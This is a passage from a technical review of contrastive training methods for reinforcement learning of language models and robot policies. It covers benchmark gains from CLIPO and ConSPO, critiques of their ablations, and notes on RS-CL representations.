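Cui and colleagues added CLIPO to GRPO and three related algorithms. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on school-level maths problems and tested it on eight benchmarks. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on harder problems and tested it on six benchmarks.

| Algorithm | School maths: without | With CLIPO | Harder maths: without | With CLIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
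| GRPO | 62.13 | 63.26 | 42.25 | 43.60 |
| GSPO | 61.99 | 62.63 | 42.87 | 43.67 |
| DAPO | 62.84 | 62.97 | 42.85 | 44.05 |
| GMPO | 62.11 | 62.76 | 42.93 | 43.76 |

All eight averages rose, which suggests the effect is real but small. With GRPO, the largest gain on a single school-level benchmark was 3.4 points, on problems made harder by extra conditions. On the original test problems, the gain was 0.2 points.

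The individual figures are not reliable to two decimal places. In the paper's separate test of different temperatures, the default setting scored 62.87 on school maths instead of 63.26, which would reduce the gain over GRPO from 1.1 points to 0.7. CLIPO scored 42.13 on the harder problems at a temperature of 0.2, slightly worse than GRPO alone.

Cui and colleagues also froze the contrastive head at its initial weights. The average fell to 62.48 on school maths and 42.63 on harder maths, so most of the gain over GRPO disappeared. Training the head seems to matter, but this experiment can't show whether the language model's own representation improved, because freezing the head also changes the reward.

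### Contrasting likelihoods instead of representations

Several other methods for language models are also called contrastive, although they don't compare representations at all. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) introduces one called ConSPO. It gives each attempt $o$ a score equal to its average log-probability per token:

$$s(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t \log \pi(o_t \mid \text{question},\, o_{<t})$$

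ConSPO scores each attempt using the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. It then puts these scores into InfoNCE, with a correct attempt as the positive and the wrong attempts at the same question as negatives. Training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Two networks that assign the same probability to every token have exactly the same ConSPO loss, even if their hidden states differ, whereas a loss that compares hidden-state vectors can differ between them. Training with ConSPO changes the hidden states, as any policy training does, but the loss sets no target for them.

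ConSPO raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on seven maths benchmarks to 44.4, against 40.0 for GRPO and 42.8 for the best alternative. The paper attributes this gain largely to the softmax, which should give more weight to wrong attempts that are more likely under the model. At the temperature used, $\tau = 10$, that effect is tiny. If two wrong attempts have scores of −0.4 and −0.8, the more likely one gets only 1.04 times the weight of the other.

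The gain may instead come from how much weight each question gets. With 16 attempts per question, the linear objective in the paper's ablation gives a question with 2 correct attempts the same total weight as one with 14. When the softmax is nearly uniform, ConSPO gives the harder question about 1.4 times as much weight as the easier one. Replacing ConSPO's objective with the linear one lowered the average to 42.7, but this changes both the softmax and the question weighting.

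The shared name makes these methods easy to confuse. *Beyond Success and Failure* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) lists CLIPO and ConSPO together as contrastive methods. The paper's method trains agents that operate a computer through its screen. It compares how much training has raised the probability of successful and failed action sequences, and favours shorter successes. *Beyond Entropy* presents Contrastive Policy Optimization, which compares a model's token probabilities with and without guidance from a reference. Neither method compares hidden vectors, so better scores from these two methods are not evidence about contrastive features.

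### Compactness, transfer and inspection

Neither RS-CL nor CLIPO comes with a measurement of effective rank. RS-CL could plausibly make its 128-dimensional vectors $z$ more compact, because its ideal similarities depend only on the pose, which has about ten numbers, and because, unlike ordinary InfoNCE, it doesn't favour spreading the vectors evenly. But the action decoder doesn't use $z$, so researchers would also have to measure the rank of the adapter's other outputs.

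The tests on new tasks measure generalisation, not frozen transfer. Kim and colleagues found improvements when they changed the colours, objects and lighting in front of the real robot, and Cui and colleagues found improvements on altered maths problems. A test of frozen transfer for RS-CL would have to include the original pretrained features and adapters trained with and without the loss, because the pretrained features may already transfer well and further training can erase some of the information in them.

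In the nearest-neighbour results, RS-CL makes the task phase slightly easier to recover across kitchens. Kim and colleagues did not fit linear probes or edit the features to see whether the robot's movements changed. An editing test would be harder to interpret here than in an agent that sees only images, because the decoder would still receive the true pose through its other input.
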